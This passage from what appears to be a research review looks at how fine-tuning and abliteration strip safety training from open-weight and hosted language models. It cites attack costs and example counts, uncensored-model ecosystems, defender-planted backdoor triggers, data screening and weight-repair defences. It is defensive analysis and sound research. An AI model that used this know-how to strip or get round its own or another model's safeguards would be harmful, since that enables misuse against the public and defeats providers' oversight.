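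The ability to retry may matter even more. The poisoner normally gets one training run, with settings that someone else chose. When Huang and colleagues simulated a provider, they chose a learning rate of 0.00001 partly because a rate that low did not make the model much more harmful. Rosati and colleagues tried four learning rates between 0.00001 and 0.0001 in a small attack on a Llama 2 chat model, using 300 harmful examples, and the model learned the harmful behaviour only towards the upper end of that range. The two experiments differ too much to compare their numbers directly, but data that fails at one learning rate can succeed at another, and only an attacker who controls the training can try several.

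The open attacker can also retry easily. For example, they could train at four learning rates and save the model at five points in each run, which gives 20 versions from four runs. They then test each version on harmful requests and on a general exam such as MMLU-Pro, and keep the best one. A poisoner would need access to the victim's finished model just to learn whether the attack had worked.

The ratio of 1,000 to 20 probably overstates the value of the extra examples. According to *Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025), a handful of harmful question-and-answer pairs can compromise a safety-trained model. An open attacker may therefore gain less from the other 980 harmful examples than from choosing the settings, seeing the results and not needing a trigger.

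### What still limits the open attacker

The open attacker still has to pay for computation. Rosati and colleagues say that if an attacker can afford to train a large model from scratch, controls on computing power would be a better answer than a defence built into one model. *Gradient Immunity* (2026) assumes an attacker with a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor and about 100 harmful examples, and similarly notes that richer attackers could train or repurpose a different model instead.

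This makes the compute limit relative, because fine-tuning a particular model is worthwhile only while it takes fewer resources than the next-best way to get an equally useful harmful model. A defence could therefore deter attackers without being unbreakable. Casper and colleagues expect such defences only to deter attackers, because they believe that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. But one developer's defence is less valuable when another developer publishes a comparable model without one, because attackers can fine-tune that model instead.

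*Gradient Immunity* studies a partly open release, in which the provider keeps control of a small set of safety-critical weights, for instance by freezing or encrypting them. The attacker can train only the other weights, and so still needs no stealth but does not have complete control of the model.

Harmful training data is easy to find for some purposes. BeaverTails, a public collection made for safety research, contains thousands of harmful questions with harmful answers, and Zloczower and colleagues took 9,000 pairs from it for their attacks. Examples of fraud are harder to find, according to Rosati and colleagues. Scarce data is less of an obstacle if the attacker just wants to remove refusals from a model that already has the dangerous knowledge, because the examples only have to teach it to answer. To teach the model something new, someone has to write or find examples that contain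 the knowledge, and a person with no expertise may be unable to tell good ones from bad.

The attacker also needs some skill to choose settings, recognise a failed run and test the result. Hossain and colleagues say that cheap methods such as LoRA and "abliteration" are making tampering more accessible. Abliteration finds the pattern of internal activity that accompanies refusals and removes it from the model. A person without these skills can download a model that somebody else has already changed. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, lists more than 8,000 models under the search term "abliterated".

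### Two reasons to keep the model capable

Stealthy and open attackers both want the model to stay capable, but for different reasons. A stealthy attacker wants this because a drop in performance could reveal the attack. When Huang and colleagues mixed more harmful examples into a customer's data, the model remained about as good at sorting film reviews, which they say makes the attack "even more stealthy". An open attacker needs a model that is still useful. Zloczower and colleagues count an attack as a failure if the model produces harmful text but has lost its fluency, coherence or usefulness.

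An attacker's reason for preserving a model's abilities affects which ones they protect. A stealthy attacker has to protect whatever the victim might test, including skills unrelated to the attack. An open attacker can let most of those unrelated skills degrade. Someone who wants phishing emails needs the model to write fluently and persuasively, but may not care if it can no longer do algebra. Someone who wants help with difficult chemistry needs the model to keep far more of its abilities. A single score for general ability may therefore be too strict a test for some attacks and too lenient for others.

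An open attacker may mix ordinary examples in with the harmful ones to keep the model from losing its general skills. The training set would then resemble a poisoner's, but the attacker could pick whatever proportion worked best.

Defenders can exploit the open attacker's need for a working model without having to detect the attack. Wang and colleagues train a model before release so that later harmful fine-tuning will damage its general ability. In a small demonstration of a simpler method, Rosati and colleagues attacked a protected Llama 2 model and asked it how to block someone's toilet. The model refused before the attack and produced a string of unconnected words after 50 steps of harmful training. After 75 steps, GPT-4 rated its answers to harmful questions at 1.22 on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5, the same as before the attack. The training left the attacker without a useful model,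 but the attacker would still have the original file and could start again with different settings.

### Hiding from people other than the developer

An attacker who controls the training may still need stealth to get the model's weights. Stealing them without being caught may be the hardest part of the whole attack. Once the weights are on the thief's own hardware, the training needs no more disguise than it would with a published model. The stolen model may even be easier to fine-tune for harm, since a developer that never meant to publish a model has less reason to make it resist fine-tuning.

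Many attackers will rent hardware. Casper and colleagues note that companies that serve closed models can use "know your customer" checks to identify their users, and a company that rents out processors could do the same. To avoid these checks, an attacker might use a false name, a less careful company or a smaller machine. These precautions take money and time, which reduces the attack budget, but they don't force the attacker to use fewer harmful examples or add a trigger. But if the company inspected the training data, the third premise would be false, and the attacker would face much the same problem as a customer of hosted fine-tuning.

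The police are a more serious worry for some users. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. The people who make it have every reason to conceal their identities and what they store and share, but they don't have to conceal anything in the training set, because no investigator has to approve it. Similarly, a fraudster has to deceive the person who reads a phishing email, but only after the training is over.

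The developer loses the chance to notice misuse. CBS News reports that Anthropic banned accounts that had used its Claude models "in ways that could support biological weapons development". Anthropic might never have known about these users if they had run an open-weight model on their own machines.

Some people who remove safeguards make no effort to hide it. In February 2024, Rosati and colleagues searched Hugging Face for language models and found 267 under "uncensored", 43 under "toxic" and 21 under "evil". Many of these models have lawful uses, such as fiction and role-play. Hugging Face had banned GPT-4chan, whose maker had trained it explicitly for harmful ends, but the site's guidelines did not clearly forbid most of the models in the search results. The researchers found no models trained explicitly for fraud or other crimes, perhaps because few people had made one or because those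 who had saw no reason to advertise it.

### When the model changes hands

The attacker needs stealth again if they pass the changed model to people who don't know about the change. Someone who uploads a model labelled "uncensored" is not deceiving the people who download it. But if the same person uploads the same file as an ordinary copy of the original, any user who tries a few harmful requests will see that the refusals have gone. To avoid this, the uploader would have to restore the refusals, hide the harmful behaviour behind a trigger and keep the model's quality close to the original's. These are the backdoor attacker's limits, and they apply even though the uploader has the same hardware, data and control of the training as before.

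This is a realistic route for an attack. Casper and colleagues point out that open-weight models are often modified and redistributed many times, sometimes across several countries, so any participant could add harmful behaviour. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* notes that every application built on a compromised model inherits the backdoor, so the harm can spread beyond the person who downloads the model to users who may not know which model their application runs on.

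A victim can also inspect the model. Tanveer built a scanner for this purpose and tried it on 22 models, five of which had backdoors. It classified four of the five as backdoored and the fifth as suspicious, but it also classified all 17 clean models as suspicious. A cautious downloader could therefore use it to decide which models to examine first, but not to show that any of them was safe.

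## What the attack takes, and how it has been used

The data an open attacker needs depends on the goal. Getting a model to stop refusing takes only a few examples, and their quality hardly matters. To teach the model a new harmful skill, the attacker needs data that contains the skill. The best-known experiments are about removing refusals.

### The 2023 demonstrations

Three papers from October 2023 showed how little it takes to remove refusals. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, tried 10, 50 and 100 harmful questions with harmful answers on two models. One was GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they trained through OpenAI's hosted service, and the other was a Llama 2 chat model with seven billion parameters, whose weights Meta had published. They tested the models on 330 harmful requests, covering 11 kinds of use that Meta and OpenAI forbid.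 GPT-4 rated each reply from 1 to 5, and the team reported the share of replies that got a 5:

| | Before | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8% | 88.8% | 87.0% | 91.8% |
| Llama 2 chat, 7B | 0.3% | 50.0% | 80.3% | 80.0% |

The run with ten examples cost less than $0.20 on OpenAI's service. On Llama 2 it took five training steps.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Shadow Alignment*, attacked eight open-weight chat models from five organisations, with 7 or 13 billion parameters. They used 100 examples and no more than an hour on one graphics processor. Before the attack, the models gave forbidden answers to between 0% and 25.5% of 200 new harmful questions, and afterwards to between 98.0% and 99.5%. For the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, 50 examples were enough to raise the rate to 93.0%. After the 100-example attack, two people rated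 76% of that model's answers extremely harmful, the top of a five-point scale.

The attack did almost no damage to the models' other abilities. Yang and colleagues averaged each model's scores on six standard tests, and no average fell by more than one point. The training examples were all in English, but the Llama 2 model also answered 98.5% of the harmful questions in Chinese and 92.5% in French.

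In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) attacked a large open-weight model with one graphics processor and less than $200, which covered both the examples and the rented hardware. Llama 2 70B was the most capable open-weight model when Meta released it. The attack cut the chat version's refusals from 744 to 5 on a set of 783 harmful questions. On two general tests, the altered model scored about one percentage point higher than the original. Lermen and colleagues counted refusals rather than judging how useful the answers were, so their result is better evidence that the altered model will answer harmful questions than that it answers them well. They did not publish the altered model, the examples or the exact method.

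### Where the harmful answers come from

The answers Yang and colleagues drew on for training averaged about 170 words, so 100 examples come to about 17,000 words, about the length of two or three long magazine articles. The team tested the model with questions about illegal activity, hate speech and malware, all of which they had kept out of the training examples. The model must have taken the content of its answers from what it had learned before fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues cite several studies that found models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining.

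Qi and colleagues also ran an attack with ten harmless examples that taught only general obedience. GPT-3.5 Turbo went from 0% to 87.3% on their measure, and Llama 2 from 0% to as much as 72.1%. Since the examples contained no harmful knowledge, the training can only have made the models more likely to use harmful knowledge they already had.

Removing refusals makes a model comply with harmful requests more often, but not much better at carrying them out. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026), a study of methods that remove refusals without fine-tuning, cites an experiment in which one such edit raised a model's compliance with unsafe requests from 0.10 to 0.47, but its score on security tasks only from 0.46 to 0.50. It also cites an experiment in which models that write code stopped refusing to insert security holes into programs, but their success rate depended on their size.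 *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, software from the research group FAR.AI, strips a model's safeguards and then separately measures what the model knows, how often it complies and how well it writes.

An attacker who wants a skill that the model lacks has to find data that teaches it. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, a study of how criminals use uncensored models, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) report that some people who publish such models train them on ordinary conversations with every refusal deleted. Others train them on harmful material to make them better at producing it. Such material is much scarcer for some subjects than for others, so adding a skill has no general price, and the low prices in the 2023 papers do not show what it would cost.

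### Newer models

The computation soon became cheaper. *Badllama 3* (2024) reports removing the safety training from Llama 3 70B in 45 minutes on one graphics processor, for less than $2.50, and from Llama 3 8B in five minutes, for less than $0.50. Lermen and colleagues' $200 included the cost of making the examples, so the drop is smaller than it looks. *Badllama 3* puts the time needed at hundreds of processor-hours in 2022, tens in 2023 and minutes in 2024, and attributes the change to better training methods. Someone who has done the training can share the result as an add-on file of less than 100 megabytes, which anyone with a copy of the model can attach.

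In April 2026, researchers at Constellation, the Anthropic Fellows Program, Brown University and other institutions evaluated the safety of Kimi K2.5, a much larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Nexairi's *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?* reports that one tester, with less than $500 of computation and about ten hours of work, reduced the model's refusals from 100% to 5% while preserving its core capabilities. The tester had experience attacking models, so a beginner might need longer.

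Many private individuals could afford the $500, which is far more than $2.50 but buys a much more capable model than Llama 3. The evaluators judged Kimi K2.5 similar to GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 in abilities that can be used for good or harm. But they found that the unaltered model refused significantly fewer requests about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons than those two did, so some people who want such help might not need to fine-tune it at all.

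Developers have had three years to respond to the 2023 results, but Young found no general trend towards newer models keeping more of their refusals after abliteration. He compared an older and a newer release in each of five pairs of open-weight models, putting the same effort into each model and then counting its refusals on 972 harmful prompts. After the usual kind of abliteration, which removes one or a few internal patterns, the newer model's refusal rate ranged from 1 percentage point lower than the older model's to 37 points higher. After a more recent method, which optimises the edit directly, it ranged from 26 points lower to 34 points higher. Only one increase, for the OLMo models with the usual kind of abliteration, clearly exceeded the variation between repeated runs. Some newer models may therefore be harder to strip of their refusals, but Young's fixed effort doesn't show what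 a more patient attacker could achieve.

### How shallow is safety training?

By Yang and colleagues' count, Llama 2's developers used about 100,000 examples to make it safe, and 100 were enough to undo that training. Qi and colleagues conclude from their own five-step attack that current safety training makes "relatively surface-level changes" to a model. The attack's speed alone is weak evidence for this, because fine-tuning may quickly teach a model anything it can almost do already. Better evidence comes from examining what safety training changed.

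One account is that it mostly changes the first few words of a reply. A model writes one word at a time, so

chance of the whole answer = chance of a cooperative opening × chance of the rest, given that opening

Suppose safety training cuts the chance of a cooperative opening from 90% to 0.1% but doesn't change the chance that the model completes the answer after such an opening. The full answer becomes 900 times less likely. An attacker who raises the chance of a cooperative opening back to 90% makes the full answer as likely as it was before safety training.

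Lermen and colleagues added a few words of agreement to the end of each harmful request and left out the standing instructions that normally precede a conversation. The original Llama 2 chat models, which otherwise almost always refused, then refused between 35% and 55% of the time. So refusal depends heavily on the opening of the reply, but not entirely, since a model whose safety training affected only the opening should have refused very rarely.

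Another explanation concerns how refusal works inside the network, and Young reviews the evidence for it. In an experiment on 13 chat models, researchers found that a single pattern of activity controlled refusal in each one. When they added the pattern, the model refused harmless requests, and when they removed it, the model answered harmful ones. Other researchers found that the weights critical to safety make up only about 3% of a model's parameters and are largely separate from those it needs for ordinary work. A third group studied a common training method that teaches a model to prefer some replies to others. They found that the method left the model able to produce toxic text but taught it to bypass that ability.

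Huang and colleagues found that as they increased the share of harmful examples in the fine-tuning data, the model's loss on its original safety examples rose, which means that refusals became less likely. Training on harmful answers also reduced the loss on harmful answers that the model had never seen. They describe this as the model forgetting its safety training and reviving harmful knowledge at the same time.

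Harmless fine-tuning damages safety training in some cases but not others, which suggests that safety training is not simply fragile. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on a popular set of ordinary instructions, its rate of the most harmful replies rose from 5.5% to 31.8%. But when Huang and colleagues trained a model on film reviews alone, it became hardly more harmful. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) reports both outcomes for the same small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The model still refused 97.8% of harmful prompts after training on school mathematics, but only 49.6% after the same procedure with general instructions. One possible reason is that general instructions show the model complying with requests of every kind, which is close to what an attacker would teach it.

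Some evidence also counts against the idea that one internal pattern controls refusal. Some of the studies Young reviews found several patterns, or found that models represent "this request is harmful" separately from "refuse this request", though other researchers dispute that the extra patterns matter much. In the forum post *White box attacks on the best open weight model*, adding simple patterns to Kimi K2.5's internal activity worked extremely well for removing a bias towards the Chinese Communist Party, but much less well for removing refusals.

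However, less than $500 of fine-tuning removed nearly all of Kimi K2.5's refusals. The attacker doesn't need to know which parts of the model produce refusals, because training determines which weights to change. If refusal is spread over many patterns, abliteration is therefore harder, but the model isn't necessarily protected against fine-tuning. There is good evidence for the broad claim that safety training leaves most harmful knowledge in place and changes whether the model uses it. The narrower claims about opening words and single patterns seem true of some models and only partly true of others.

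### Image models

The most serious documented use involves image-generating models. Casper and colleagues say that modified open-weight models are now the usual tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, based partly on reports by the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such material online and works to have it removed. They also cite a 2025 study by Hawkins and colleagues of models altered to make sexual images of real people.

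A model can't draw a private individual who isn't in its training data, so anyone who wants that person's likeness has to supply pictures. The data for adding this skill may be easy to get, because many people have photographs of themselves online. The makers of child abuse material have to hide from the police.

### Text models published as "uncensored"

Most people who make altered text models do so openly. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counts such models on Hugging Face from January 2024 to early March 2026. The researchers collected 17,727 candidates by searching for 55 terms and adding everything from 15 prolific publishers. GPT-5 rejected about 30% of these as irrelevant. It classed 3,471 as original uncensored models and 8,164 as compressed copies, which can run on ordinary computers. The remaining relevant entries were combinations of models and collections of harmful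 training data. Nobody checked a sample of GPT-5's decisions by hand, so the error rate is unknown.

Lin and colleagues had reported 11,598 uncensored models on Hugging Face in 2025, but their broader count included any model without proper safeguards, even one whose developer had never given it any. Their most popular example, with over 19 million downloads, is Mistral-7B-v0.1, a base model that was uncensored without any attack. They started from 1,218 models that they knew to be uncensored and used a program to find others by following the links between models and the data or parent models behind them. They then tested a random sample of 84 results, and all were uncensored, which suggests that fewer than about 4% of the results were wrong by their definition.

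Some models labeled "uncensored" still don't comply with every unsafe request. 10a Labs cites a 2025 survey by Sokhansanj of 8,608 such models, which complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests.

The number of uncensored models has grown quickly since November 2025, when a free tool let people remove a model's refusals with a single command. People published about 89 original uncensored models a month before then, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months afterwards. The tool uses abliteration rather than fine-tuning, and by early 2026 it accounted for 54% of new original models. Fine-tuning is therefore no longer the main way people make these models, at least the ones they publish.

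Not every maker labels a model "uncensored". Lin and colleagues describe one model whose page didn't mention safeguards but listed a harmful dataset among its training data, so a reader could work out that the model was uncensored. None of these counts include people who alter a model and keep it to themselves.

10a Labs also found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that people had built with the models. It classed 411 (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning that their makers designed them for hacking, fraud, writing malware or other uses that exploit the missing safeguards. The other 1,232 could serve good or bad purposes. General chatbots were the largest group, at 37%, and only nine applications were dedicated malware generators. These figures don't measure how often the applications were used to commit crimes, and many may have hardly any users. They averaged about seven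 stars each, GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark.

Some uncensored models are made for commercial use. Venice.ai, which sells access to AI models, commissioned an uncensored version of a model developed by the French company Mistral AI and advertised how rarely it refused. Other people then uploaded 73 repackaged versions of it to Hugging Face.

### Services for criminals

Lin and colleagues searched seven online directories of AI tools for services that run on such models. They identified the models behind 188 web applications, 52 of which used an uncensored model. The uses these 52 offered included erotic role-play, some of it involving children, as well as unrestricted chat and help with hacking and malicious code. One service reportedly had more than 14,000 active users, many of whom paid $19.99 a month.

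Anyone could find these 52 services in a public directory. The same team also found 32 listings related to uncensored models on three underground forums, where sellers advertise while trying to avoid the police. Experienced forum members taught newcomers to build their own alternatives to WormGPT and FraudGPT, two chatbots that criminals sell to other criminals.

A criminal wouldn't necessarily choose a model that never refuses. *Malla* (2024), an earlier study of such services, identified the models behind several of them. DarkGPT and FreedomGPT both advertised their lack of censorship. FreedomGPT ran on an uncensored version of Llama 2, but DarkGPT used Davinci-003, an older OpenAI model that lacked the usual safeguards and whose weights were not public. The two Davinci models in the study wrote better malicious code and phishing material than the two uncensored open-weight models.

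It is also unclear how many criminals do any fine-tuning themselves. Casper and colleagues cite 2025 work by Simonovich that identified open-weight models fine-tuned for malicious tasks. But the hacking tools that 10a Labs examined were mostly conventional programs built around someone else's uncensored model. Their makers had put the malicious part into the prompts, the connected tools and the interface.

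## Defences that need control of the training run

Many proposed defences against harmful fine-tuning are steps such as inspecting the training data or refusing to deploy the result, so they work only for a provider that fine-tunes models on its customers' behalf. They cannot stop people who publish uncensored models, because those people change the weights on their own machines.

### Before, during and after fine-tuning

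Researchers usually sort these defences by when they act. *Targeted Vaccine* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three stages. Huang and colleagues use the same three and add an earlier one, in which the developer keeps harmful text out of pretraining.

| When the defence acts | What the defender does | How often the defender pays for it | Once an attacker has the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
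| Before release | Trains the model so that later harmful fine-tuning works less well | Once | May still work |
| During fine-tuning | Screens the data, adds safety examples or limits how far the model can change | For every request | The attacker leaves it out |
| After fine-tuning | Repairs the weights or refuses to deploy the model | For every request | The attacker leaves it out |

A defence that acts during or after fine-tuning is an extra step in the training procedure, so whoever runs the procedure can skip it. About two-thirds of the defences that Huang and colleagues tabulate are of this kind. Researchers have tested many of them on open-weight models such as Llama 2, but in those experiments the researchers act as both the customer who supplies the data and the provider who does the training. The tests therefore don't show that these defences protect open-weight models from an attacker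 who runs the training.

Outside hosted services, these methods can still help someone who fine-tunes a downloaded model for an honest purpose avoid accidentally weakening its refusal of harmful requests.

### The hosted threat model

In Huang and colleagues' threat model, the customer uploads a dataset in which a share p of the examples is harmful. Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, write this as

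D_user = (1 − p) × D_B + p × D_H

where D_B stands for the harmless data and D_H for the harmful data. With 1,000 examples and p = 0.1, about 100 are harmful. The model also covers p = 0, because entirely harmless data can sometimes weaken refusals too. The provider doesn't know p in advance.

Huang and colleagues assume that the provider has two datasets of its own for building a defence, one pairing harmful questions with safe answers and the other pairing harmful questions with harmful answers. The second must not overlap with the attacker's data, because stopping an attack that uses the same examples the defence was built on is little evidence that the defence would stop others.

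A defence is judged on two conditions. The model must stay safe after a realistic amount of fine-tuning, and it must learn the customer's task about as well as it would have without the defence. The second condition rules out barely training the model. It also counts against repeating the safety training after every request, which could undo some of what the customer paid for and would be very expensive.

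The customer in this threat model has no say in the training settings, but real services have been less strict. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *BackdoorAlign*, could set the number of passes through the data and a learning-rate multiplier when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service. According to OpenAI's customer guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*, the company saves the model after each of the last three passes and lets the customer use any of these versions. An attacker using a hosted service can therefore experiment a little, though every attempt goes through the provider's checks.

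Huang and colleagues' threat model covers both careless customers and deliberate attackers who want to frame the provider. They cite SB 1047, an AI safety bill, as an example of a law that could make the provider liable for the model's answers, but California's governor vetoed the bill in September 2024.

Framing a provider by fine-tuning its model to misbehave seems possible but not very attractive. A provider that keeps the uploaded file and the account details can show who did it. The plan could still embarrass a careless company, because a court or a newspaper might ask why its checks let the file through. But anyone who wants to show that a service is unsafe can do so openly, as Qi and colleagues did in 2023 with their attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

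Deliberate attackers probably more often want a capable model's help with something it would normally refuse. The motive affects which checks are useful. A customer who wants to frame the provider needs only a few harmful answers and may have them before anyone looks at the account, but a fraudster needs the model to keep working for weeks, which gives the provider much longer to notice.

### Screening the data

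The simplest defence is to run every example through a moderation model, a classifier that labels text as harmful or harmless, and to train only on what it passes. Huang and colleagues measured the errors of one such classifier. It missed 7.71% of harmful examples and wrongly flagged 3.64% of harmless ones. If m is the share of harmful examples it misses and f the share of harmless ones it flags, the harmful share after screening is

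p′ = (p × m) / (p × m + (1 − p) × (1 − f))

In a set of 1,000 examples with p = 0.1, about 8 of the 100 harmful examples would remain, and the provider would lose about 33 of the 900 harmless ones. The harmful share would fall from 10% to 0.9%. Qi and colleagues used ten examples in their smallest attack, but those ten were the whole training set, so eight harmful examples among 867 harmless ones should have much less effect.

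A provider can also reject the whole file instead of deleting examples, but then false alarms become a bigger problem. If they occur independently at the rate above, 98% of honest files with 100 examples will trigger at least one. The provider therefore has to tolerate some flagged examples, or it will reject nearly everybody.

False alarms will mostly affect customers who have a good reason to handle unpleasant text. In *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, a post on a Microsoft support forum, Ayala (2025) describes an organisation whose training job was stopped because Microsoft's check flagged some of its data as violent, although the classifier it was training needed those examples. Other customers may not allow inspection at all, and Akram and colleagues point out that privacy rules and contracts can prevent a provider from reading everything a customer uploads.

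A classifier that reads the text can't identify examples that look harmless but still weaken the model's refusals. Seal, a method in Huang and colleagues' survey, instead filters examples by their effect on the model, removing those that would most raise the loss on safe answers after fine-tuning. Another method, BDS, estimates how likely each example is to be safe and gives doubtful ones less weight in training, so an honest customer loses less when a safe example is misjudged than if it were deleted.

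Screening can be evaded, as several published attacks on commercial services have shown.

### Limiting drift during training

A harmful example that gets through the screen still has to change the model. Some defences limit this change by adding a penalty to the quantity that the training minimises:

loss on the customer's data + (λ / 2) × (distance from the safe weights)²

The larger λ is, the closer the model stays to the safe one. Suppose a model has a single weight θ, with a safe value of 0, and the loss on the customer's data is (θ − 1)² / 2, which is lowest at θ = 1. With the penalty, training settles at θ = 1 / (1 + λ), which is 0.5 when λ is 1 and 0.1 when λ is 9. The penalty limits useful and harmful learning alike, so if a provider sets λ very high, the model will keep its refusals but learn almost nothing from the customer's data.

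Lisa, one of the defences in the survey, uses a penalty of this type. The provider alternates between training on its own safety examples and training on the customer's data, and the penalty keeps either phase from moving the weights too far. Lisa was an attempt to avoid a problem with earlier defences, which mixed safety examples into the customer's data. According to Huang and colleagues, that approach needs more safety examples, and so more computation, as the customer's dataset grows.

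Constrained fine-tuning penalises drift in the model's answers instead of its weights. The penalty is the KL divergence between the fine-tuned model's word probabilities and the safe model's, and it is heaviest on the first few words of the reply. Those words largely determine whether the model refuses, so later words can change more freely to suit the customer's task.

Another defence is to find the weights most important to safety and freeze them during fine-tuning. A team that tried this found that it didn't reliably prevent the damage, and suggested that fine-tuning can get around the frozen weights by changing the others.

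Wang and colleagues took a different approach in BackdoorAlign, which leaves the weights free to move but ties refusal to a secret known only to the provider. It works like this:

1. The provider writes a few safety examples, each a harmful question with a refusal. Wang and colleagues used 11, one for each category of harm in their test.
2. It generates a secret string of 150 random tokens and puts it in front of the standing instructions in the safety examples, but not in the customer's examples.
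3. It fine-tunes the model on both sets together.
4. When the customer uses the model, the provider silently adds the secret string to the start of every conversation.

The training minimises

sum of −log P(a | s, u) over the customer's examples + sum of −log P(a | k + s, u) over the safety examples

where u is the question, s the standing instructions, a the answer and k the secret string. The model learns to refuse harmful questions when k is present. Harmful examples in the customer's data may even strengthen this association, because they show the model what happens when k is absent.

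Wang and colleagues attacked two models with 100 harmful examples and counted every reply without a refusal phrase as a success for the attacker:

| | Llama 2 chat, 7B | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 3.3% | 5.5% |
| Attack, no defence | 94.9% | 75.6% |
| Attack, with 11 ordinary safety examples | 34.9% | 60.0% |
| Attack, with 11 safety examples and the secret string | 3.6% | 14.9% |

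Refusal phrases are a crude measure, but GPT-4's ratings of the replies, from 1 (harmless) to 5, showed a similar pattern. On GPT-3.5 Turbo the average was 4.86 without a defence, 4.55 with ordinary safety examples and 1.73 with the secret string. The attack also made the model less capable, and the defence neither reversed this nor made it noticeably worse. The model's score on a school science test fell from 82.5% to 69.8% in the attack and was 69.2% with the defence.

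BackdoorAlign is a backdoor that the defender plants. Wang and colleagues used random tokens as the trigger so that customers could not guess it and look for ways around it. A customer who had the weights could leave the trigger out, and would probably have a model that answers harmful questions. The protection therefore depends on the provider controlling what goes into every conversation, as well as the training.

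### Repairing the weights afterwards

A provider can also let the training run normally and then try to remove the harm from the finished weights. Antidote does this in three steps. The provider takes its collection of harmful questions and answers, identifies the weights that matter most for producing those answers, and sets them to zero:

repaired weight = (1 − m) × fine-tuned weight

where m is 1 for the weights it has identified and 0 for all the others.

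A related method, IRR, only cancels the change that fine-tuning made to the identified weights:

repaired weight = safe weight + (1 − m) × (fine-tuned weight − safe weight)

Suppose the customer's fine-tuning moved a weight from 0.50 to 0.62, and a defence identifies that weight as harmful. Antidote sets it to 0, which also removes whatever the weight did for ordinary tasks before fine-tuning. IRR returns it to 0.50, which undoes only the change from fine-tuning but leaves in place any harmful knowledge the weight already held.

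In Safe LoRA, the provider subtracts the weights of the original, unaligned model from those of the safety-trained one (for example, Llama 2 from Llama 2 chat) to find the directions in which safety training moved the weights. The provider then projects the customer's update onto the space that these directions define, which discards the rest of the update.

Before the customer's training starts, the provider adds security vectors, a temporary component that makes the model produce harmful answers. The loss on a word is −log p, where p is the probability the model assigns to that word. Harmful answers that are already probable therefore produce little loss, and the customer's harmful examples barely change the main weights. After training, the provider removes the component.

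Repair doesn't depend much on how the training was set up, whereas Antidote and other papers found that early defences could fail when the learning rate or the number of training passes changed. But Akram and colleagues note that a provider may not know which examples did the damage or how they altered the model, and that the customer may fine-tune the same model again.

The evidence for all these methods is most relevant to careless customers, and less relevant to someone who is trying to beat the provider's checks. This is because nearly every team whose tests Huang and colleagues describe used either undisguised harmful data or ordinary harmless data.

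### What providers check in late 2026

The large providers' documents describe simpler measures than these, mainly screening the data and testing the finished model. Huang and colleagues report that OpenAI and Google began filtering uploaded data after the first published attacks.

OpenAI tests each fine-tuned model in 13 categories, including hate, self-harm, sexual content involving minors and advice on committing crimes. If the model's failures in any category exceed that category's fixed threshold, OpenAI blocks it from deployment and tells the customer which categories it failed.

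OpenAI also appears to screen the data before training. In *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, a post on the company's developer forum, a customer quotes a message rejecting a training file for having "too many examples that violate OpenAI's usage policies". The customer had run every example through the public moderation tool, which flagged none. The company's internal check must therefore be stricter than the public tool or cover something else, such as the file as a whole.

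Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes two checks for OpenAI models on its Azure service. Before training, Microsoft scans the data for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm, and the job fails if the scan finds material above a set severity. After training, Microsoft simulates conversations with the model and doesn't make it available if too many replies are harmful. Customers can't change the thresholds, and they don't pay for a job that fails either check. These rules refer to GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are older models, so Microsoft may have changed them since.

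Both companies tell customers which category caused a failure. This helps honest customers correct their data, but it also gives dishonest ones useful feedback.

Most of OpenAI's customers can no longer fine-tune its models, whatever its checks would allow. OpenAI closed the fine-tuning service to new customers in May 2026, and on 2 July to organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can train only versions of GPT-4.1, and must stop on 6 January 2027. On 14 January, OpenAI will shut down GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and the models fine-tuned from them, so a customer who trains one just before the deadline will normally have about a week to use it. In its notice, OpenAI gives no reason for ending the service, so the notice isn't evidence that attacks were the cause.

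After OpenAI's announcement, the software company Tessl reported that business customers could still fine-tune Google's Gemini through Vertex AI and Anthropic's Claude through Amazon Bedrock.

### Why stealth partly returns

*Detecting adversarial fine-tuning (2025)* lists three places where a provider can catch an attack: the training data, the finished model and the model's replies while it is in use. A provider that finds something wrong can refuse the data, reject the model or close the account. An attacker who fine-tunes through the provider may therefore have to use fewer harmful examples, or accept a less harmful model, to pass these checks.

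Akram and colleagues see stealth as the common feature of these attacks, because a provider that checks only the model's performance on its official task will not notice that the model has become unsafe. But OpenAI, for example, leaves customers to judge that performance themselves, and a deliberate attacker does not have to convince anyone else that the model does its task well. Good performance on the official task is more dangerous when the customer is careless, because it may convince the customer that nothing has gone wrong.

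An attacker who uses a hosted fine-tuning service needs only some stealth because they are also the model's user. They have to deceive only the provider, whose tests are mostly automatic and cover a fixed list of harms, whereas a backdoor attacker has to deceive a victim who may use the model for years and test it in unexpected ways. However, the provider can also monitor every query and shut off the model at any time.

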